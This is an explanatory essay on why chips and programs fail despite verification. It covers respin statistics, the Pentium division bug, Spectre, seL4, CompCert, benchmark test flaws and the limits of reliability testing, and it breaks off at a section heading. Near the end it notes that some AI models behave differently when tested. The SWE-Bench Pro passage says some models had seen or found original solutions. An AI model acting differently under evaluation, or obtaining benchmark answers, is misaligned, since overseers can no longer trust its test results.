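For some parts of a chip, engineers can state a property exactly and have a program prove it for every possible input. They might prove that two devices never write to the same memory at once, or that the gates compute the same thing as the written design they were made from. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) lists access rules, privilege changes and communication protocols as good candidates for proof. Arithmetic units are also good candidates. A whole chip usually has too many states for this kind of proof, which would also need a model of the software and devices around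 the chip.

Some faults appear only after software has run for a long time. If an operating system needs 10 billion clock ticks to start, a simulator running at 1,000 ticks a second would take 116 days to start it. Engineers can instead use an emulator, which runs the design on reconfigurable hardware. Rahman and colleagues put emulator speeds in the megahertz range, and at a million ticks a second the same job would take under three hours. The finished chip, at 3 billion ticks a second, would take about three seconds.

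Engineers therefore first test a design at length on manufactured chips. They check the first chips for design faults, and the factory later tests every copy for manufacturing defects. Correcting a design fault usually requires a respin, in which engineers change the design and have the chip manufactured again. That can take months, whereas a programmer may be able to release a software fix the same day. Processor makers can repair some faults by updating microcode, a layer of instructions stored inside the processor, but they can't rewire chips that people have already bought.

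### How often a new chip works the first time

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-verification tools, has surveyed the industry with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 people, of whom 320 work on chips with a fixed design and 284 work on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reload after manufacture. Only 5 per cent of the fixed-design group reported a chip that needed no respin (correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again), down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The figure was about 30 per cent for two decades before falling to 24 per cent in 2022, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023).

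Schedules have slipped too. In 2022, 66 per cent of fixed-design projects were late. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75 per cent were late in 2024, and most projects were late again in 2026.

Five per cent of 320 is 16 people. If the 320 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone would not explain the fall since 2024. The larger doubt is about who responded. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the survey began recruiting through a sample provider in 2024 and advises caution about comparisons with earlier years, but Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's sample as drawn randomly from industry lists. The 2026 group also included many people who work on processors and AI accelerators,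 which are unusually complicated chips. Siemens benefits if chipmakers conclude that they need better tools.

Even a real fall wouldn't have to mean that engineers had become careless. If a chip has n blocks, and each is right the first time with probability r, independently of the others, the whole chip is right with probability

rⁿ

If each block independently has a 98.8 per cent chance of being correct, a chip with 100 blocks has about a 30 per cent chance of having no faulty blocks, and a chip with 250 blocks has a 5 per cent chance. Experience may also matter. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the decline in 2024 was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a rival toolmaker, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many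 as four respins, so they don't necessarily count a respin as a failure.

Mistakes in logic and function remain a major cause of respins. In a blog post on the new results, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster also names firmware (software built into the device), power, timing, safety and security as causes. He says the study does not establish why first-time success fell.

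A respin normally happens before customers get the chip, so these figures are a better measure of the checks before manufacture than of the product. The FPGA results are closer to what customers experience. Of the FPGA engineers who answered, 98 per cent reported at least one serious fault that had reached production. FPGA teams spent 51 per cent of their project time on verification, compared with 49 per cent for fixed chips, so they don't appear to be checking less. The faults therefore don't clearly support Halpern's view that ease of change encourages people to release unfinished work.

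### Intel's division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made division errors. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Every Pentium of that design had the same fault, so repeating the calculation on a second one would have given the same wrong answer.

The Pentium used a method called SRT division, which resembles long division on paper but works in base 4 with digits from −2 to 2. If d is the divisor and p is the remainder so far, each step chooses a digit q and computes a new remainder:

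p′ = 4p − qd

The processor looked up q in a table, using the leading bits of p and d. All the digits still to come can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3 to the quotient, so the method works only if each step leaves

|p′| ≤ 2d/3

Five entries held 0 when they should have held 2. A division that reached one of them could leave a remainder of nearly 8/3 times the divisor, too large for any choice of later quotient digits to correct.

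Intel estimated that one random division in 9 billion would give a wrong result, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM assumed more divisions a day and a higher chance of error in each, and estimated one error every 24 days. Intel eventually offered a replacement to any owner who wanted one, and recorded a charge of $475 million.

The condition on p′ is well suited to proof because it is short and exact. Randal Bryant showed in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* (1996) that Intel could have found the bad entries automatically. Intel later made proof a regular part of its arithmetic work. Roope Kaivola and colleagues used proof instead of coverage-driven testing on the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions. They describe the project, which took about twenty person-years, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification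 in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009).

### Faults in processors already on sale

Processors still have faults even though some of their parts have been proved correct. Intel and AMD publish lists of known faults, called errata, for processors they have released. Flavien Solt, Patrick Jattke and Kaveh Razavi collected 2,563 entries for Intel Core and AMD processors since 2008 in *RemembERR* (2022). The same fault can appear in several processors' lists, so the number of distinct faults is smaller.

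Many of these faults occur only when several conditions are present at once, such as a change of power level while a particular setting is on. If a fault requires three independent conditions, and each is present in one test in 100, only one test in a million will trigger it. Most users will probably never notice such a fault, so the number of errata is a poor guide to how often processors fail. Similarly, the Shuttle's software contained hundreds of undiscovered errors while crews flew with it safely.

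### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor can also be unsafe even when it computes every value its specification requires. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two methods of stealing data through side effects of techniques that make processors faster. An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does to the values in registers and memory, but generally not how long the instruction takes, so designers are free to make processors faster.

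One way to save time is to guess. When a program reaches a branch, the processor predicts which way it will go, continues, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Paul Kocher and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* how to exploit this:

1. The attacker repeatedly gives another program permitted values, so the processor comes to predict that a safety check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a forbidden value. While the check is still unfinished, the processor reads a secret byte that the check should have protected.
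3. It uses the byte to choose one of 256 places in memory to read next, which copies that place into the cache, a small, fast store.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but the cache keeps its new contents.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fast one identifies the byte.

Meltdown used a similar trace in the cache to read the operating system's protected memory, mainly on Intel processors.

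In terms of D, S ⊢ R, the processors could meet S, but people had relied on a false domain assumption, that discarded work leaves nothing an attacker can read. Ruling out the leak takes a different kind of specification. If T(p, s) is everything an attacker can time when the public data are p and the secret is s, then for any two secrets s and s′ the processor must satisfy

T(p, s) = T(p, s′)

A proof that every instruction returns the right value doesn't show that this condition holds. Rahman and colleagues describe tools that label secret data and track where it goes. Such a tool raises false alarms if engineers set it to assume the worst, but it may miss real leaks if they relax it.

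### Processors that silently compute wrong answers

Engineers usually expect broken hardware to stop or report an error, but in 2021 engineers at Meta and Google described processors that kept working and occasionally gave wrong answers. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta, traces missing files to a single processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes a core that made an encryption error and reversed it when decrypting, so the data looked fine until another core tried to read it.

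Google found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, a rate of very roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a job spread over 1,000 processors has a 63 per cent chance of using at least one faulty processor.

These are random failures, because the defect is in particular copies. Spare copies help, but only if someone compares their answers, since nothing else shows which copy is wrong. If each of three processors is faulty with probability p, independently, a majority vote is unsafe when at least two are faulty, which has probability

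3p² − 2p³

For p = 1/1,000, that is about three in a million. If broken parts report that they are broken, a single working copy is enough, and the probability falls to one in a billion. The engineers at both companies called for software that can detect or tolerate such errors, so in this case programmers have to make up for unreliable hardware.

### Writing the specification for a chip

Royce expected the specification of a hardware device to take 30 pages. *Autoformalizing Memory Device Specifications with Agents* (Ernst, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2003 standard for DDR2 memory chips has 128 pages and the 2020 standard for DDR5 has 496. Memory chips are among the most repetitive chips, but their standards must cover many commands and the minimum waits between them.

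These standards are written in ordinary language, with diagrams and tables. Ernst and colleagues translated 13 of them by hand into formal models of which commands are allowed when, which often took hours to days per standard. They then had AI agents attempt the same task, and for some standards the agents got the structure exactly right.

Comparing two such models by trying every sequence of commands is hard because the work grows roughly as bᵏ for b banks (separate sections of the memory) and k commands. For four commands, bᵏ is about a million with DDR5's 32 banks but 16 with two. Since the banks behave alike, Ernst and colleagues conjecture that sequences of four commands on one or two banks are enough. They planted more than 1,000 errors, and short sequences exposed all of them, but they have not yet proved the conjecture, and they checked timing separately. Parnas credited repetition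 with making hardware easier to test, and it may also make hardware specifications easier to check.

A few days' work adds little to a long chip project. Ambiguity is probably the bigger problem, because two engineers can read the same sentence differently and each build something that passes their own tests. Zheng and colleagues warn that AI tools can also produce tests and proofs that pass every available check without capturing what the designers intended.

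Nobody has a good figure for how many respins this causes. Schirrmeister said the survey attributed 70 per cent of them to design errors caused by specification changes. But in its 2022 results, Siemens named design errors as the leading root cause of functional faults and listed changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as another problem, so his figure may combine the two.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even when every block is correct and every proof succeeds, because different teams own the parts and nobody specified how they should work together. Wording each part's specification better would not fix this. Leveson makes the same argument about accidents.

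### Margins in mechanical equipment

Mechanical engineers can often protect people from causes they haven't identified by making a part stronger than it needs to be. Suppose that the average strength of a batch of cables is m times the load, and that the standard deviation is 10 per cent of that average. The load is then

(m − 1)/(0.1m)

standard deviations below the average strength. If strengths follow a normal distribution, about 1 cable in 2,300 is too weak when m is 1.5, but only about 1 in 3.5 million when m is 2. Real cables may not follow that curve so far from the average, but a thicker cable is still safer, whatever weakens it. Wear also tends to be gradual, so an inspector may find a crack before the part breaks.

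Chip designers also use margins, running a chip at a higher voltage or a slower clock than it needs. This protects it against variation in its materials and temperature, but it would not have corrected the five wrong entries in the Pentium's division table.

### What remains of hardware's advantage

Much hardware has a narrower purpose than most software. A division circuit has one right answer for each pair of inputs, and engineers can write the rule on one line. Memory chips and adders are also easier to verify because their structure repeats.

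Chip interfaces also last a long time. The instruction sets of today's PC processors descend from one that Intel introduced in 1978 and has mostly added to since. Engineers designing a new processor can therefore reuse old tests and much of an old reference model, while a programmer writing a new business program may have neither.

Hardware errors are expensive, so managers have a reason to pay for all this checking. Hardware's advantage here comes more from that financial incentive than from the nature of hardware, and software's owners could choose to spend as much, as NASA did on the Shuttle.

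None of these advantages applies to every chip. In the 2026 survey, 97 per cent of fixed-design projects included at least one embedded processor. The behaviour of such a chip depends partly on its software, so engineers have to verify that software too if they want to show that the whole product works.

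## Whether failures come from wrong specifications or wrong programs

Parnas, Brooks and Smith all thought that the hard part of software is working out what it should do. If they were right, serious failures should come mostly from wrong or missing requirements. Programs proved correct should also fail sometimes, because a proof does not check the choice of goal or the assumptions about the domain. Several researchers have counted errors by source, and others have looked for bugs in proved programs.

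### Errors in spacecraft software

In the early 1990s Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied the errors that engineers had found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary that shares the title of her 1993 paper, reports 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

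Behavioural faults, in which the program performed the right function incorrectly, made up 52 per cent of the errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo. In other cases programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or had put the wrong value in a condition. The rest were mistakes in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft. These categories alone do not establish that the programmers were to blame.

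Most of the faults within the software arose because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing. Faults in how the software interacted with its surroundings came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, such as programmers and systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety were more often design mistakes. The same error can therefore count as a wrong program or a wrong specification, depending on how far back the investigator traces its cause.

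Lutz's sample also overrepresents requirements errors, because it contains only errors that engineers found late in testing. Suppose a project starts with 100 coding errors and 20 requirements errors. Early tests compare the program with those same requirements, so they might catch 95 of the coding errors but only 4 of the requirements errors. Requirements errors would then make up 16 of the remaining 21 errors, or 76 per cent, up from 17 per cent at the start. Her figures are therefore better evidence of which errors are hard to catch than of which are easy to make. However, the errors that are hard to catch matter more for the safety of a spacecraft.

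Other studies of requirements report similar findings. Bell and Thayer, in *Software Requirements*, analysed two very different sets of requirements at the defence company TRW and found surprisingly similar problems in both. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concluded that engineers on complicated projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

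Those discoveries don't always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at changes that engineers made to the requirements of seven spacecraft after problems in flight. They were surprised to find that engineers rarely made these changes because an earlier requirement was incorrect. The engineers mostly added requirements, to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or had limitations. If a sensor breaks and engineers rewrite the software to do without it, they record a change in the software's requirements, even though the cause was a random hardware failure.

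### One accident, two classifications

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers the longest period of these collections and is the most openly subjective. It classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. She and her colleagues at NASA judged that additional code could have prevented the problem in 22 incidents (40 per cent). They attributed only 16 per cent to ordinary programming mistakes and none to a compiler, programming language or operating system. In 85 per cent of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, which makes a fault harder for other equipment to detect.

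Missing code often means a missing requirement, but Prokop doubts that it is fair to criticize the people who write requirements for this. With enough hindsight, one can write a requirement against any failure. In 2007, a software error affected F-22 fighters that crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement that calculations work across the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error.

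The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 can be classified as either kind of failure. Its navigation system shut down when the software tried to convert a number above 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. Prokop's team counted this as a programming mistake. The official inquiry blamed errors of specification and design, because engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number within range. In the notation D, S ⊢ R, a domain assumption that was true of Ariane 4 was false of Ariane 5. Both classifications are reasonable, so a count of causes depends on which one the researcher chooses.

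The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is a clearer case. The specification for its navigation data required thrust figures in newton-seconds, but a program on Earth supplied them in pound-seconds, a unit about 4.45 times as large. The specification was right, and the spacecraft was destroyed because the program did not meet it. Prokop's team classed this incident as a data error, so it is not among the 16 per cent.

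### Industrial controls and medical devices

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found a similar pattern in industrial control systems. Its *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to explain why such systems fail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents HSE analysed as percentages, and the numbers of incidents below are calculated from them.

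| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification was the primary cause three times as often as design and implementation. But with only 34 incidents, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 per cent, even if they were a random sample. HSE published the book to show that people could have prevented such incidents, so it may have preferred cases with a clear lesson. The analysis also hasn't changed since the first edition in 1995.

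HSE studied the failures of control systems, which include sensors, valves and wiring as well as programs. If bad specifications are the leading cause of these failures, the difficulty may be in deciding how to control a process, whatever equipment is used. This supports the view that goals are hard to state, but gives no reason to think they are harder to state for software.

Better data were scarce in 2007, when the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* found that few surveys of software projects publish their definitions, methods or raw data. It cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) study that attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7 per cent, to faulty software. The true number of software failures is probably much higher, because hospitals and manufacturers reported few device failures of any kind. An earlier government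 survey of more than 1,000 device failures found that only 1 per cent had been reported to the FDA.

Of those 242 recalls, 192 (almost 80 per cent) involved defects that programmers had introduced while maintaining the software. This fits Halpern's complaint that owners keep revising programs that work. The figures don't show how many of these defects came from wrong specifications for the changes and how many from programming errors. HSE's second-largest category, changes after commissioning, doesn't separate the two either.

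Program bugs also continue to cause serious trouble. In September 2004, controllers at a centre in Palmdale, California, lost voice contact with the aircraft they were guiding because a timer in their communications system had reached zero and shut the system down. The US aviation authority knew about the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a fix arrived, but they did not. The backup failed within a minute. The National Research Council cites a New York Times report that, at least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

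These studies moderately support the prediction that serious failures come from requirements. Their results all point the same way, but they relied on judgement to classify errors, and most used small or unrepresentative samples. None supports a precise figure.

### A specification that a useless program can meet

Sorting a list shows how a program can meet its specification and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer specifies only that the output must be in order. If the output is b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, then

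bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring items in the wrong order. A proof that the program meets it would be valid.

As with Sha's fast sorting program, the engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Let a be the input list, b the output, and count(x, a) the number of times x appears in a. The missing condition is that for every x,

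count(x, b) = count(x, a)

If a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input, only one output is correct for a list of numbers. The engineer might still forget to require that the program finish. Many proofs show only that any answer the program gives is right, so a program that runs forever can be proved correct in this sense. The specification also doesn't fix the order of customers who share a surname, so when a list is sorted by surname, two people called Smith may come out in either order. That matters if someone has already sorted the list by first name and expects the Smiths to stay in that order.

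Even a task that everyone understands, such as sorting, takes several attempts to specify, and for Smith's refrigerator the attempts would never end.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A specification can also be too strict. In 2026 OpenAI found many examples in two sets of programming problems that AI companies use to compare their models. The problems come from real projects. For each one, the model gets a description of the problem and the existing code. The code it writes is then run against tests it can't see, so those tests act as the specification.

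One of the sets, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems, each of which three experts had independently checked in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems from the set. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had not mentioned, and the other 7 had miscellaneous flaws. OpenAI says in one place that the tests in all 82 reject correct solutions, and in another that the flaws were in the tests, the descriptions or both.

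One description asked for a tool that draws diagrams of programs to show the types of certain values. The original programmers' solution included a new function called get_annotation, and the tests loaded that function by name, so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. Another description covered only one of three faults that a programmer had fixed together, but the tests checked all three.

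The auditors expected to find flaws in these 138 problems because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The 59.4 per cent therefore does not apply to the whole set. The share for all 500 problems is at least 16.4 per cent (82/500), which assumes that none of the other 362 had a flaw.

OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent could not be solved because the tests were too narrow or the instructions ambiguous. By either count, more than 100 of the 731 public tasks have a bad specification.

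The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, solving all the others would give a score of only 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses at what the tests required, and some models had seen or found the original solutions.

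The audits don't measure how often working programmers write bad specifications. Programmers wrote the original tests to protect one repair from later changes, and using a function's name does no harm for that purpose. The tests became specifications only when researchers used them to judge other solutions. Still, experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified specifically for this kind of flaw, and they missed at least 82.

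### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a large program is for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet a specification of what the kernel should do. The code is about 17 times as long as the longest proved programs that Parnas knew of in 1985.

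*What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes two ways to keep a program and its specification in agreement. Engineers can generate the program from the specification, or they can write it separately and prove that the two match. Klein's team did the latter, in two steps. Between the abstract specification and the C code they placed a more detailed executable specification, and they proved that each level does only what the level above allows:

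behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Anything the team could prove about all behaviours of the abstract specification was then true of the code as well.

The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. It took some 20 person-years, including work on the tools, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. Writing the abstract specification, which states what the kernel should do, was a small part of the project, at about four person-months.

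Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144, about one for every 60 lines. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to make a change. During the earlier step, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, and roughly half of them corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design. Mistakes were therefore common both in the tested code and in the decisions about how it should work.

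The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by extending the proof to the machine code. The assumption about hardware remains, and the kernel's proofs do not rule out timing leaks, which Spectre exploits. They also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel. If an owner gives a faulty program permission to delete files, seL4 will let it delete them, as its specification requires.

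### CompCert and its unproved parts

CompCert is a C compiler, and most of it comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the resulting versions. If two versions gave different results, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

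*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes a three-year testing project that reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. Every ordinary compiler tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. The project also found errors in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but these were in the front end that read the C program, which had no proof at the time, and in the description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction can hold only a 16-bit number. The description left out this limit, so CompCert could use numbers that did not fit without violating its proof.

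After about six years of computer time, Csmith had found no errors in the proved parts of CompCert, which optimize code to run faster. The other compilers all had errors in the corresponding parts. This is strong evidence that proof removes errors from the part it covers. It is less informative about programs that are hard to specify, because users already agree on what a compiler is for.

Older proofs sometimes failed because they described the machine too simply. Jon Bentley published a proof of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. The program finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that real computers limit the size of a whole number, often to 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum is 2.8 billion, which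 on many computers becomes a negative number. The program then looks for the middle at a position that doesn't exist. The reasoning was sound for mathematical whole numbers, which have no size limit. The mistake went unnoticed for years because few people searched lists that long.

### Proved distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three distributed systems that researchers had built with formal proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). In each system, several computers have to agree on shared data even when messages arrive late or machines stop. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

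Eleven of the bugs were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. None of the bugs were in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although such rules are notoriously hard to get right.

Proved programs do fail, as predicted, and they fail outside the part that the proof covers. But only 3 of the 16 bugs came from a badly stated goal. Most came from mistaken assumptions about the proved program's immediate surroundings, such as how an operating system saves a file or how large a message can be. In D, S ⊢ R, the weakness was mostly in D, in a part that engineers can check by experiment. Fonseca and colleagues checked it with a testing tool they built for the boundary between proved and unproved code, which could detect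 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and their goals were unusually clear. The designers of a hospital's record system would have many more chances to state the wrong goal.

### Proofs and specifications written by AI

Proofs long took too much work for all but a few programs like these, but AI models have begun to reduce that work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages and had AI models write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny fills in many steps of a proof automatically, whereas Lean users have to supply more of them. On an older set of problems in which models only had to complete proofs in Dafny, the best result had risen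 from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year, so the figures for the three languages are probably out of date too.

The models in that study started from specifications supplied by other people. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) also had models write the specifications, for 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a satisfactory specification about half the time. A satisfactory specification had to reject every wrong result, unlike the one that allows an empty list, and accept every right result, unlike many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Models completed fewer than one in twenty proofs on their first attempt. Judging by progress in Dafny, that success rate has probably improved the most since then.

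AI models can do better when a careful document already exists. For example, the agents that formalised memory-chip standards for Ernst and colleagues were translating decisions that a committee of engineers had made and written down.

If one model writes both the program and its specification, it may put the same misunderstanding into each. The proof will then succeed, but it will show only what Smith called relative consistency. Someone still has to read the specification and judge whether it describes the right behavior. This takes much less work than reading the program if the specification is short, but many systems have long specifications.

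When proofs take little effort to produce, they can also help people check specifications. An engineer can give a model a deliberately useless program and ask it to prove that the program meets the specification. If the specification required only that the output be in order, the model would soon prove that a program returning an empty list meets it, and the engineer would know that a condition was missing. This method finds only the mistakes that a person or model tests for.

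### Systems with and without a natural specification

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds argues that few systems have a specification that anyone could write down precisely and consistently. He thinks that once engineers have a good one, proving a program correct is expensive but not really difficult. Dodds proves properties of software at Galois, which *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes as a contract research shop whose projects have included parsers, cryptography and systems that control physical equipment.

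According to Dodds, the most useful specifications rest on simple mathematics, are easy to reason about, and describe what happens at a clear boundary. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. The specifications of compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries fit this description well, and these systems are also the best-known successes of formal proof. If Dodds is right, seL4 and CompCert are weak evidence of how proof would work for a word processor, because researchers chose systems that suited it.

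When he asks clients for a specification, some give him two slides and others a 7,000-page document. If his team finds that the system does something the document rules out, the client may answer that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago. When he tries to write a specification with them, they often have no opinion about the unusual situations he describes, because they have never needed one.

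His main example is PDF, which has a maintained standard, many programs that read it and an enormous supply of sample files. But a user who can't open a file tends to blame the program, so developers try to make their programs repair files that break the standard, and each does it differently. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but the specification did not match existing programs or settle what they should do.

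Web pages had the same trouble, since browser makers also repaired badly written pages in their own ways. The current standard for HTML, the language of web pages, addresses this by specifying step by step what a browser should do with such a page. So the incentive to repair files doesn't make a specification impossible, though people may have to negotiate one. Browser makers had strong reasons to agree because users expect a page to work in every browser. Dodds's claim remains convincing for a browser as a whole, which also has to be fast, pleasant to use and safe.

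The HTML standard also has a large set of shared tests. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that the AI model GPT-5.2 had translated a program for reading HTML from Python to JavaScript in a few hours. The translation passed more than 9,000 of these tests. Willison did not have to explain what the program was for or decide how it should treat unusual pages, because other people had settled those questions over many years.

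Translating an existing program may be the most common case in which a specification already exists. The old program gives an answer for every input, and engineers can require the new one to match it. Dodds also counts tests as partial specifications, and likes them because they are immediately useful and take programmers little effort. According to the newsletter Computer Things, however, a test is a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. A test that the output is 3 when the input is a list whose largest number is 3 meets this criterion. The test that loaded get_annotation by name does not, since a programmer could rename the function without changing what any user wants.

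A faithful translation also reproduces the old program's mistakes, some of which users may have come to rely on, and its assumptions about the environment it runs in. Ariane 5's navigation software did what it had done on Ariane 4, and any comparison with the Ariane 4 software on Ariane 4's flight path would have found no difference.

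## How much testing and use can show

A proof about a program relies on assumptions about the program's surroundings. Running the program in those surroundings tests the code and the assumptions together. How much a long record without failures shows about a system's safety depends on how rare a failure people want to rule out. For airliners, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explain why testing can't confirm a rate that low.

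### The time a claim requires

Butler and Finelli consider a program that receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is (1 − p)ᴷᵀ, which is very close to

e^(−λT)

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. Suppose that the program has just run for T hours without failing. A high failure rate would make such a record unlikely. For 95 per cent confidence, testers rule out every rate that would produce a record this good less than one time in twenty. The limit is the rate at which e^(−λT) = 0.05, or

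λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours without failure supports a claim of at most about one failure in 333 hours. A claim of one failure in 10⁹ hours requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. For 99 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

Littlewood and Strigini come to much the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees T hours without failure, they calculate that the chance of another t hours without failure is

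T/(T + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion more. Anyone who expects a billion must have had strong reasons before the test began. The developer's past success is one possible reason, but it doesn't add much. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if all n of a company's earlier projects met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes.

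The requirement of no more than one failure in 10⁹ hours is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, that rate gives about a 10 per cent chance that a particular critical system will fail on one of them, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing can support less demanding claims. The computer system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was originally supposed to fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies. Littlewood reports that people doubted whether anyone could demonstrate this, and that a new analysis of the plant found once in 1,000 would be enough. By the same calculation, the number of simulated emergencies the system must handle without failure falls from about 30,000 to 3,000. Testers can also run these simulations one after another without waiting for real emergencies. They can't save time this way with an aircraft's flight controls, which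 process ten or more inputs every second.

The 3/T rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test conditions resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the system. Some AI models behave differently when tested, which breaks the second assumption.

### What more copies can and can't do

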